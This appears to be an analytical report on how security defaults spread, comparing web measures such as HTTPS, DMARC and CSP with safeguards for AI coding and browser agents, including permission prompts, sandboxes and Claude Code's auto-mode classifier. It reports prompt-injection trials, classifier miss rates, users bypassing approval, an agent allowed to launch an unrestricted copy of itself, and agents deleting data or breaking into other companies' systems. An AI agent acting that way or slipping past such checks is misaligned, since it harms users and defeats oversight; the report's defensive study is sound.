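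Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the one above. If those are shares of all active command-line users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permitted nearly anything. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about 24% of all users had these dangerous rules. Both 48% and 24% are high for a product whose main protection was asking for permission first.

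OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had set a permanent rule that let Codex start an unrestricted second copy of itself. OpenAI's staff probably understand the risks better than most users, so better information alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

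The `python` rule weakens a permission prompt the way `unsafe-inline` weakens a CSP. People wrote both exceptions to get ordinary work done, but attackers can use them too. Anyone checking only whether the safeguard exists would still count it.

Permissions also tend to widen over time. Wang and colleagues found that most products make it easy to grant an agent more access during a session but do little to help users take it back. Only two, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policies, supported narrowing access in any form. Someone who clicks "always allow" to finish an urgent task may therefore forget about it and still be exposed months later.

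Few projects appear to set permission limits in the agent configuration files that their developers share. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 of these files from public code repositories and found permission limits in fewer than 1%. Such limits appeared in 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that automates jobs such as testing. Madatha calls the result only indicative because the search software was unreliable and found just 31 real examples. Developers may also keep their limits in private settings. Even so, the result fits the other evidence that people rarely write strict policies when given a way to write their own.

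### How far each safeguard gets

These products fall short at different levels of adoption.

| Safeguard | Offered | Switched on | Enforced | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Yes | Off by default, uptake unknown | Yes, when on | Closes many routes for data theft but doesn't stop injections |
| Codex sandbox | Yes | On by default, share of users who leave it unknown | By the operating system | Weaker where users have broad rules |
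| Claude Code permission prompts | Yes | Bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions | Except where an allow rule applies | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Comet approval gates | None found in 2025 | No | No | No |
| Aider sandbox | No | No | No | No |
| Login or key for MCP servers | Yes | About 59% of servers | Yes, when on | Flaws in all 119 OAuth servers tested |

Companies can stop their employees from turning a safeguard off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a settings file that permits only the two sandboxed modes, so staff can't choose Full Access. Individual users decide for themselves, and whether they leave the safeguard on depends largely on how often it hinders their work.

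On that measure, sandboxes do much better than prompts alone. Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted someone, and Trębacz and colleagues report that such interruptions drove people to Full Access mode and broad rules. An agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, so if 7% need approval, the user sees dozens of prompts. The median user in Google's test of HTTPS warnings saw fewer than one warning a week.

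## Can agent platforms set defaults the way browser makers did?

Makers of agent software can change a default for their own users faster than browser makers can, but no company can do it for agents in general. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, its automatic check on an agent's actions, would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. The change took effect on most plans a week later and had reached every plan by late September. Google took fifteen months to get Chrome's SameSite rule from announcement to full rollout. Anthropic's change was easier because auto mode removed interruptions that users disliked, and no outside website had to adapt to it. A vendor that removed a useful ability by default would probably meet much more resistance.

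### Who can change an agent's default

With agents, several companies share the kind of control that a browser maker has over its browser.

| Who | What they can restrict | For whom | How users can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What the model agrees to do | Every agent that uses the model | Use another model |
| Maker of the agent software | Tools, prompts, sandbox and network access | Users of that product | Change a setting or install another agent |
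| Operating system | Files, programs and connections | Any agent on the computer | Give the agent wider access |
| Browser | Requests to websites | Agents that work through that browser | Use another browser |
| Cloud host | Which models and features it offers | Customers who get the model through that host | Buy from another host or the model provider |
| Steward of a shared protocol | What the standard requires | Tools and agents that follow the standard | Ignore the requirement |

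The maker of the agent software is most like a browser maker, because its program runs the tool calls and can refuse any of them. A model provider reaches more agents but has less control over each. When another company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the other company decides which tools the agent has and whether it runs in a sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI provide both the model and the agent software for their own products, Claude Code and Codex.

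An operating system can stop any agent, whoever made it, but it can detect only roughly what the agent is doing. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE* that filtering at the operating-system level may disrupt other network activity on the same computer. They expect the strongest control over browser agents to come from changes to the browser, but those need the browser maker's cooperation.

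Cloud hosts affect defaults partly through the models they offer. On Amazon Bedrock, Claude Code's auto mode works only with newer Claude models, so a session with an older model starts with permission prompts. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* describes how the mode appeared only with some models.

MCP's maintainers can write a requirement into the standard, but they can't make anyone follow it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the security of the protocol's access controls depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone". Many of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found still let anyone use their tools.

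A company's administrators can also override the vendor for their staff. Claude Code has a setting that turns auto mode off across an organisation, and Anthropic's *Changelog* records a fix that made the setting apply to sessions already running. Individual users can return to permission prompts with a keyboard shortcut.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode relies on a classifier, a second model that decides whether a risky action may go ahead. Anthropic gives an example from its own incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some exist only on the user's computer, and others sit on a server that colleagues share. In auto mode, the task would go roughly like this:

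1. The agent lists the branches. This changes nothing, so Claude Code runs the command without review.
2. The agent proposes a command that would delete the old branches on the shared server. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, finds none that apply, and passes the command to the classifier.
3. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions hidden there can't influence it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't argue for its own plan.
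4. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. It flags the deletion, so a slower second pass considers the command again.
5. The classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
6. The agent receives the reason and tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts.

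A separate scanner looks for injected instructions in whatever the agent reads, and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

The second pass makes auto mode less annoying but less safe. In Anthropic's early tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked only 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so these rates may be out of date.

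Auto mode can also make narrow exceptions. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access by default. The agent names the sites a command needs, and if the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those sites for that command only. With CSP, a website's developers had to work out and maintain such a list themselves. Having the agent draft the exceptions removes much of that work, but the protection then depends on the classifier rejecting bad requests.

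### Six months from preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* noted that an administrator had to approve it and that it wasn't available on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments, because its classifier might let some risky actions through.

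Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic had stopped charging those customers for the classifier's extra tokens a week earlier. It left the mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude through the API or a cloud host, to give their administrators time to review it. A later version, 2.1.283, made it the default for them too by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described that version in *Claude Code Modes Compared*.

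On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

Claude Code still starts with the old checks in scripted runs and at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Nobody can answer a prompt during a scripted run, so Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Anthropic is therefore willing to keep a strict default in some cases, even when the default stops work.

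### How the classifier compared with people

Anthropic's main evidence is its study of paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands they saw. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the prompts alongside the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, so the testers' attention added almost nothing, though they had little at stake. Anthropic also chose obvious commands, which may have been easier for the classifier to catch than the real cases in Anthropic's early tests, where it missed a larger share. The study didn't include a sandbox, which could have stopped some of the commands without anyone having to judge them.

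Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

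This comparison uses real work, but it's weaker evidence about what caused the difference. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or have used it for safer tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both groups. Auto mode sessions probably contained more actions, though, which would make their lower figure more impressive. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the percentages are based on.

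Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, for a prompt injection trial. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 attack scenarios ten times against Claude Code and Codex, with and without their automatic checks.

| Agent and model | Attack success with no checks | Attack success with the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

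The trial is better evidence for Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex than for Anthropic's auto mode. Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model rather than against either check, so attacks designed to fool the checks might succeed more often. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

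Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by adding artificial attacks to real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, but on a set Anthropic hadn't seen, the strengthened classifier also caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed.

### Who gained protection and who lost it

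Anthropic presents auto mode as an improvement for people who had stopped checking what they approved. Making it the default helped many of them, but the change didn't automatically reach the people who took the most risk. In Claude Code, an option typed at launch overrides saved settings, and Anthropic's default applies only when there is neither. People who always launch it with the option to skip permissions therefore keep skipping them, and people who saved bypass mode in their personal settings are asked at most once whether to switch. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode before the change, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure since.

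Auto mode probably helped people most if they had left the prompts on but written very broad approval rules. It suspends rules such as one allowing every `python` command, so the classifier reviews those commands. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply.

For people who read each prompt carefully, the new default replaced their own decision with a fallible check. Anthropic calls this "arguably a regression". Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, objects that an update may have loosened a team's security "without anyone signing off on it". In late November, roughly two months after the default reached every plan, Ganglani still thought almost nobody had noticed. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had happily chosen auto mode months earlier but pointed out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about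 it.

The tester study suggests that careful reviewers are rare, but they may be most common where mistakes do the most damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their caution may not be typical.

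The change probably made the average user safer but careful users somewhat less safe unless they switched back. It did this by giving the agent more freedom than permission prompts allowed, so it's a poor precedent for defaults that remove abilities.

### What agent vendors can do that browser makers couldn't

Agent vendors can measure the effects of a default more directly than browser makers could. Chrome's engineers had to infer broken logins from signs such as reloaded pages, whereas Anthropic can count how often users approve a prompt and how often the classifier blocks an action. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. With figures like these, a vendor can see within days whether a new restriction blocks too many actions.

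Vendors can also change some safeguards without waiting for users to update. Anthropic has been moving the classifier's checks onto its own servers. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely, in which case new sessions start with permission prompts.

An agent may also be able to work around a restriction safely, which a web page can't do. If CSP blocks a script that a menu needs, the menu stays broken until a developer fixes it, whereas an agent can look for another way to finish the task when a reviewer blocks its command. In the illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's Auto-review denied seven actions, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of them. A mistaken block may therefore cause only a short delay, which would let vendors be stricter than a website's developers could be.

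Safeguards that reduce interruptions can spread quickly even without a new default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Within about a week of its release, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app. Outside users might adopt it more slowly, because the staff had access to it before the public and may have felt some pressure to use it.

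But vendors can loosen a default as quickly as they can tighten it. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a release on 1 July 2026 that let the agent make a decision itself and carry on if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds.

### Competition for users who want autonomy

Vendors sell agents partly on how much they can do unattended. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive, so the 25% isn't a reliable estimate of its effect. The figure is still attractive to advertise, and a default that blocked network access would be unlikely to produce a similar one.

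Chrome could enforce the SameSite rule because website owners had to repair whatever it broke or lose most of their visitors. A restriction on an agent doesn't pressure anyone else to repair what it breaks. If Codex blocks a website that a user needs, the user has to approve an exception, change the setting or install another agent. OpenCode and Aider have fewer restrictions by default. Their code is public, so even if their makers adopted stricter defaults, users could remove them.

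Vendors can still compete on security when it doesn't make the product less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced automatic reviewers in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic used the trial by Trajectory Labs to advertise its lead over OpenAI's Codex. That gives OpenAI a reason to improve Auto-review, but neither company has much reason to turn off live browsing by default, because customers would notice the loss immediately and could get the feature from a competitor.

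A large company can resist this pressure by choosing one setting for all its staff, whereas an individual developer who wants fewer limits has nobody to overrule them. Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and its platform engineering manager also stopped the classifier from approving messages to other people.

### Rules that websites could publish for agents

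Agent vendors also lack a shared way to find out which actions a website's operator considers safe. An agent clicks and types at positions on a screen, and a click at the same position might open an email or delete it. Meng and colleagues propose an "agent sitemap", a file in which the operator lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a plain name. Rules can then refer to those names instead of to buttons.

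The researchers wrote a sample for Amazon. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker there for no more than $50.

| What the browser sends | Name in the sitemap | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|
| A request to see the cart | ViewCart | Allow |
| A request to change the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| A request to submit the order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is $50 or less |

A model derives these rules from the user's request before the agent reads any product pages, and the user confirms them. If a product review contains hidden instructions to buy a $900 laptop, the agent may follow them and click the order button. A browser extension then compares the total with the spending limit and blocks the request. An attacker could split a purchase into two orders of $49, so the rules can also limit the number of orders. The rules wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong item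 for $49.

The extension added 7.25% to 15% to response times in tests, and leading models chose the right rules more than 94% of the time. Writing the sitemap took more work. The researchers wrote one by hand covering 51 actions on GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. They think software could automate much of this work. A site would also have to update its sitemap whenever a relevant page or request changed.

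*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a similar file, `agent-permissions.json`, in which a site could state what agents may click or submit, how quickly they may act, and when a person must confirm an action. The file can't block anything by itself, so it works only if agents choose to follow it. The same is true of `robots.txt`, the file sites have long used to ask search engines' crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

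Meng and colleagues expect websites to write agent sitemaps because developers already write Content Security Policies (CSP). That is optimistic, because websites have adopted CSP slowly and mostly in weak forms. Agent sitemaps do have an advantage over CSP because trusted outsiders could write them, as volunteers already maintain the EasyList filters that ad blockers use. A few well-maintained files for popular shops, banks and email services might protect many users before most websites wrote their own.

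If Chrome enforced such files, Google could restrict any agent that worked through the browser, including rivals' agents. That would give Google much the same power over agents as it has over cookies. But Google also makes its own agents, so competition authorities might object, as Britain's did when Google planned to remove third-party cookies.

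## Do laws and purchasing rules speed adoption?

Laws and purchasing rules can speed adoption a great deal, mostly when they name a specific measure that outsiders can check. In October 2017, the US government told its agencies to set up their domains so that mail servers would reject forged email from them. Within a year, the share of those domains with a reject policy rose from under 10% to at least 74%. No major law yet seems to require a particular restriction on AI agents, and the closest European rules don't apply until December 2027. Private rules could work sooner, because a payment network or a large customer can refuse an agent that doesn't comply.

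### Orders to the US government's own agencies

In June 2015 the White House gave federal agencies until 31 December 2016 to move all their public websites to HTTPS. *HTTPS Everywhere for Government* (Scott, 2015) also announced a public dashboard to monitor progress. Besides moving to HTTPS, sites had to send HSTS, a header that tells browsers to use only HTTPS for that site and stops users from clicking past certificate warnings.

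According to 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), the share of main federal domains using HTTPS rose from around 30% to around 75% in those 18 months. The share with HSTS rose from 2% to 43%, with a sharp increase in the last month before the deadline. Subdomains did worse, partly because many agencies had no complete list of them.

The order probably brought forward a change that most federal sites would have made a few years later, since HTTPS was spreading across the whole web at the time. In October 2016, only about 33% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS and 3% used HSTS, roughly where the government had been when the order came out. 18F, a government technology office, concluded that the order was essential. It had helped agencies comply, so it had a reason to think well of the policy, but the comparison with popular sites and the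 rush before the deadline both support its view.

A quarter of the domains still missed the deadline. A second order from the Department of Homeland Security, in October 2017, gave agencies 120 days to finish the move to HTTPS. The order also covered DMARC, the system for dealing with forged email. A domain's owner publishes one of three DMARC policies: `none` leaves the decision to the mail provider, `quarantine` sends forgeries to the spam folder, and `reject` blocks them.

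A `reject` policy can also block an agency's real email. Suppose an agency hires an outside company to send its newsletter. If nobody has set up that company as an approved sender, the newsletter looks forged and mail providers reject it. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, the text of the order with guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, sets out a schedule that gave agencies time to find such problems:

1. Within 30 days, submit a plan.
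2. Within 90 days, publish a DMARC record with at least a `none` policy and an address for receiving reports.
3. Use the reports to find legitimate senders that would fail the check.
4. Within a year, change the policy to `reject`.

The department scanned the domains itself, and agencies had to report their progress every 30 days. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) cites counts by the email security firm Agari showing that about 18% of federal domains had a DMARC record when the order came out and 85% had one a year later. SecurityWeek (2018) reported that 851 of the 1,144 domains Agari was monitoring had met the requirement.

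A rival firm, Valimail, found lower compliance, with just over 50% of federal domains compliant at the deadline, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018). The firms may have counted different domains or applied different tests. Both found a large increase, but Valimail also found that domains that never send email were much more likely to comply. The measure can't block legitimate email from those domains, and CSP also spread fastest where it broke nothing.

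### The same measure with a lower minimum

Google and Yahoo announced a DMARC rule of their own for 2024. Since that February, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to publish a DMARC record, authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that a domain that reaches the threshold even once counts as a bulk sender permanently. But a `none` policy is enough, so this record satisfies the DMARC requirement:

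```
v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

The DMARC record "v=DMARC1; p=none;" doesn't ask mail providers to block anything, and it has no address for reports, so the domain's owner doesn't learn about forgeries. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record in July 2026. About a fifth of them used exactly this text, with or without the last semicolon.

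In Helme's June 2026 crawl, 51.4% of DMARC records were set only to monitor forged emails, 25.1% to quarantine them and 23.4% to reject them. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, and its *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison with the federal order.

| Rule | Minimum policy | Time since it took effect | Domains with DMARC | Domains that enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
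| US federal order | `reject`, after a year | One year | 85% | At least 74% |
| Google and Yahoo | `none` | About two years | 52.1% | 22.9% |

The federal figure for enforcement counts only `reject`, while the other also includes `quarantine`. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the minimum, because EasyDMARC counted the 1.8 million most popular domains, many of which don't send enough email to fall under the rule. Agencies also had to obey their own government and received help from it. But these factors can't easily explain the whole difference, because among domains with a DMARC record, the great majority of federal ones enforced it, compared with fewer than half of the others.

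The mailbox providers' rule increased the use of DMARC. EasyDMARC found valid records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 47.7% in 2025, a rise that EasyDMARC (2026) attributed to companies rushing to comply. The wider rule also reduced email that arrived without any proof of its sender. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's estimate that Gmail users received 65% fewer such messages. Google could refuse unauthenticated mail itself, so it got much of what it wanted without making senders adopt a strict DMARC policy.

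Google enforced the rule gradually. It returned error codes that identified the problem and gave senders a dashboard that showed whether they complied. In November 2025 it began rejecting more of the mail that broke its requirements. Google's FAQ is inconsistent about the penalty for a missing DMARC record. One table lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, but the list of error codes includes one for slowing the sender's mail. Either penalty is mild compared with blocking all of the sender's mail.

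### Payment pages: a strict rule that got weaker

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security requirements for businesses that accept cards. Version 4 deals with attackers who add a script to a shop's payment page and copy card numbers as customers type them. The main requirement, quoted in Adyen's *Our script compliance guide*, is that a shop must authorise each script on the page, check that nobody has altered it, and keep a list of the scripts with a written reason why each is necessary. A related requirement makes shops watch for unauthorised changes to the page.

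Many shops also have scripts on their payment pages that count visitors, measure adverts or run a customer-service chat. Version 4 originally counted a script as necessary only if the page needed it to take a payment. According to Report URI's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and Requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1*, shops that read this strictly would have had to remove nearly everything except the payment form. Version 4.0.1 accepts any "business or technical justification", so a shop can keep its chat window if it writes down why it wants one.

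The council that maintains the standard then made a larger concession. In January 2025, two months before the requirements took effect, it announced that it was removing them from the form used by merchants who outsource all their card processing (Malone, 2025, *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*). These merchants now only have to confirm that their site isn't susceptible to script attacks. The council cited complaints about complexity. It said the requirements remained in the standard, and left it to banks and card brands to decide what merchants must prove.

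Nobody appears to have published a count of scripts on payment pages before and after March 2025, so the rule's effect is unclear. Helme's crawl can't measure that effect because it covers only home pages, and many of his company's customers use CSP only on sensitive pages, such as those for accounts and payments.

Compliance with the standard has been poor over the longer term. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites Verizon figures showing that full compliance fell from 43.4% of organisations in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. The last fall may be temporary, because businesses were preparing for version 4. Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement. A merchant's own bank usually monitors compliance, and a bank that imposes heavy penalties risks losing the merchant as a customer.

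### Which features of a rule mattered

These cases differ in four ways that probably affected the results.

| Rule | Named measure | Deadline | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal HTTPS order | HTTPS and HSTS | 18 months | Public scans | No fine |
| Federal email order | DMARC set to `reject` | One year | Government scans | No fine |
| Google and Yahoo's rule | Any DMARC record | February 2024 | Automatic, as mail arrives | Slower delivery or loss of support |
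| PCI DSS on scripts | A justified list, by any method | March 2025 | Self-assessment or audit | Fines from banks or card brands |

A reliable check seems to have mattered more than a large fine. Agencies faced no fine, but anyone could look up which ones had missed the deadline, and the department sent reports to their chief information security officers. Merchants can face penalties of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, according to industry sources that Park and Hastings cite, but nobody can check the quality of a merchant's written justifications by scanning its systems from outside.

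Park and Hastings conclude instead that larger penalties are associated with higher compliance, but their evidence is weak. They had no compliance rates for the US health privacy law HIPAA or Europe's data protection law, so they estimated the rates from the number of organisations that regulators had punished. By that method, estimated compliance would be 100% if a regulator never punished anyone.

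*The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) argues that regulation needs technical requirements that outsiders can verify. Chile's cybersecurity law took effect in January 2025, and the government designated 915 operators of vital services that December. Mellafe found faulty email authentication at 84% of them, but they had been designated only about six months earlier and had had little time to improve. The American orders are better evidence for this argument.

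### No agent law names a restriction

The EU AI Act's most detailed safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. An ordinary programming or email agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must protect them against manipulation and give people an effective way to oversee and stop them. A stop button doesn't limit what an agent can reach before someone presses it, and the Act doesn't specify a sandbox, a network restriction or approval for each action.

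These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act. High-risk systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to work from weren't ready.

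The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission may soon use the Act against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents broke into other companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying both companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this conduct. An investigation could push both companies to contain their agents better during testing, but it might do little for customers' agents, which run under settings the customers choose.

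From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to supply products with secure default settings and to limit the ways an attacker can get in. Since September 2026, they have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The law would probably cover agents that people install on their computers, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with unrestricted network access is secure by default. A regulator could argue that it isn't, and a vendor could reply that the agent's automatic checks are enough. The law also largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and this exemption may cover some of the least restricted agents.

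The main American state AI laws address harms far more serious than an ordinary theft of someone's email. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. A developer could comply with both and still sell an agent with no sandbox, though publishing a framework may make a company more careful.

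| Rule | Specific restriction on agents | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None, beyond a way to stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | None | Already applies | Up to 3% of yearly sales |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None, but secure defaults required | December 2027 | Fines |
| SB 53 | None | January 2026 | Fines |
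| RAISE Act | None | January 2027 | Fines |

These laws have dates and penalties, but unlike the successful web orders, they don't name a specific restriction or give outsiders a way to check compliance.

### Official advice and how it can become binding

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026. NIST writes standards and guidance, which private companies can generally ignore. CISA and allied agencies issued guidance on agents in May 2026, which is also voluntary and has no deadline or penalty.

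Advice can still shape later requirements. NIST published a guide to trustworthy email in September 2016, and the Department of Homeland Security drew on it for the order it issued 13 months later. Officials could also base requirements on guidance about AI agents, first for the government's own use and then for its suppliers.

Lawmakers and buyers would have to decide what to require. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) told NIST that "there is no universal configuration" for a secure agent. They list ten factors that affect the risk, including the sources an agent reads, what it may do and whether its actions can be undone. An internal programming agent that reads only trusted files needs different limits from a customer-service agent that reads email from strangers. HTTPS was much easier to mandate because nearly every website could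 use it in the same way.

Checking compliance would also be harder. The government could see from outside whether a website used HTTPS, but an agent's sandbox settings are usually on a private computer or in a company's account. Tool servers are an exception. Zhou and colleagues scanned the internet and found thousands of MCP servers that required no login. A rule requiring a login for every server that holds private data would be specific and take little away from legitimate users, and automatic scans could find many violations. That makes it a better candidate for an early mandate than a ban on live browsing.

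### Buyers, payment networks and insurers

A large customer can require a restriction by contract, without a new law. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that NIST's AI centre believes security concerns are already holding back the use of agents in federal agencies. If so, a vendor with stronger safeguards could win more business, which would partly offset the pressure to give agents more freedom.

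Under the US defence budget law for 2026, the Pentagon must develop security requirements for its AI suppliers. Mahmood, who wrote for an advocacy group that wants the government to use more agents, objects that the law sets no timetable for the requirements and covers only companies that sell to the military. The requirements could still reach other customers if vendors found it cheaper to build one secure product for everyone than a separate one for the military. But a vendor can offer the stricter settings only to the customers that demand them, as OpenAI did when it first released Lockdown Mode.

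Payment networks have more direct control. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in which an agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that can carry limits on its use. If the user sets a spending limit, the network can decline any purchase above it, even when injected instructions caused the agent to attempt it. The network checks every purchase and the penalty is immediate, much as when Gmail refuses a message. The spending limit protects only the user's money, so the agent could still leak their email.

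Networks would also have to resist the pressure that weakened the script rules. They earn money from each purchase, so a limit that often blocked legitimate purchases would reduce their revenue and annoy shops. Spending limits are more likely to last than a requirement that users confirm every payment, because most purchases stay within the limit and nobody notices it.

Insurers have mostly started by limiting their own losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. A company with such a policy has to pay for that harm itself, which gives it a reason to restrict its agents. But the clause doesn't specify which safeguard to use, and a company that hasn't read it won't change anything. Insurers could have more influence by covering agents only if the customer runs them in a sandbox.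 Many cyber insurers set a similar condition after heavy losses from ransomware, when they began requiring a second login step. Insurers would still need a way to check what customers report about their safeguards.

Vendors could also agree on minimum security measures, which would remove the fear of losing customers to a less restricted competitor. Mahmood argues that American competition law discourages AI companies from coordinating on security, and wants regulators to say clearly that coordination is allowed. Google and Yahoo introduced their email requirements together, but those applied to the people sending mail to their users. If agent vendors jointly removed a feature from their own products, it would look more like an agreement between competitors to offer customers less.

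### Could a mandate lock in weak safeguards?

Critics of security mandates argue that companies do the minimum and then stop, so a rule locks in a weak measure. Berezin found that most of the DMARC records added after 2024 met only the minimum Google and Yahoo had set, and that the share of records with an enforced policy was falling slightly in the summer of 2026.

The falling share of DMARC domains that enforce their policy doesn't prove that Google and Yahoo's rule held anyone back. Many of the domains with a `none` policy would probably have had no DMARC record without the rule, and each new `none` record lowers the share even if no domain weakens its policy. EasyDMARC found that the number of domains with an enforced policy was still rising in early 2026. The better criticism is that Google and Yahoo never told senders to move from `none` to an enforced policy.

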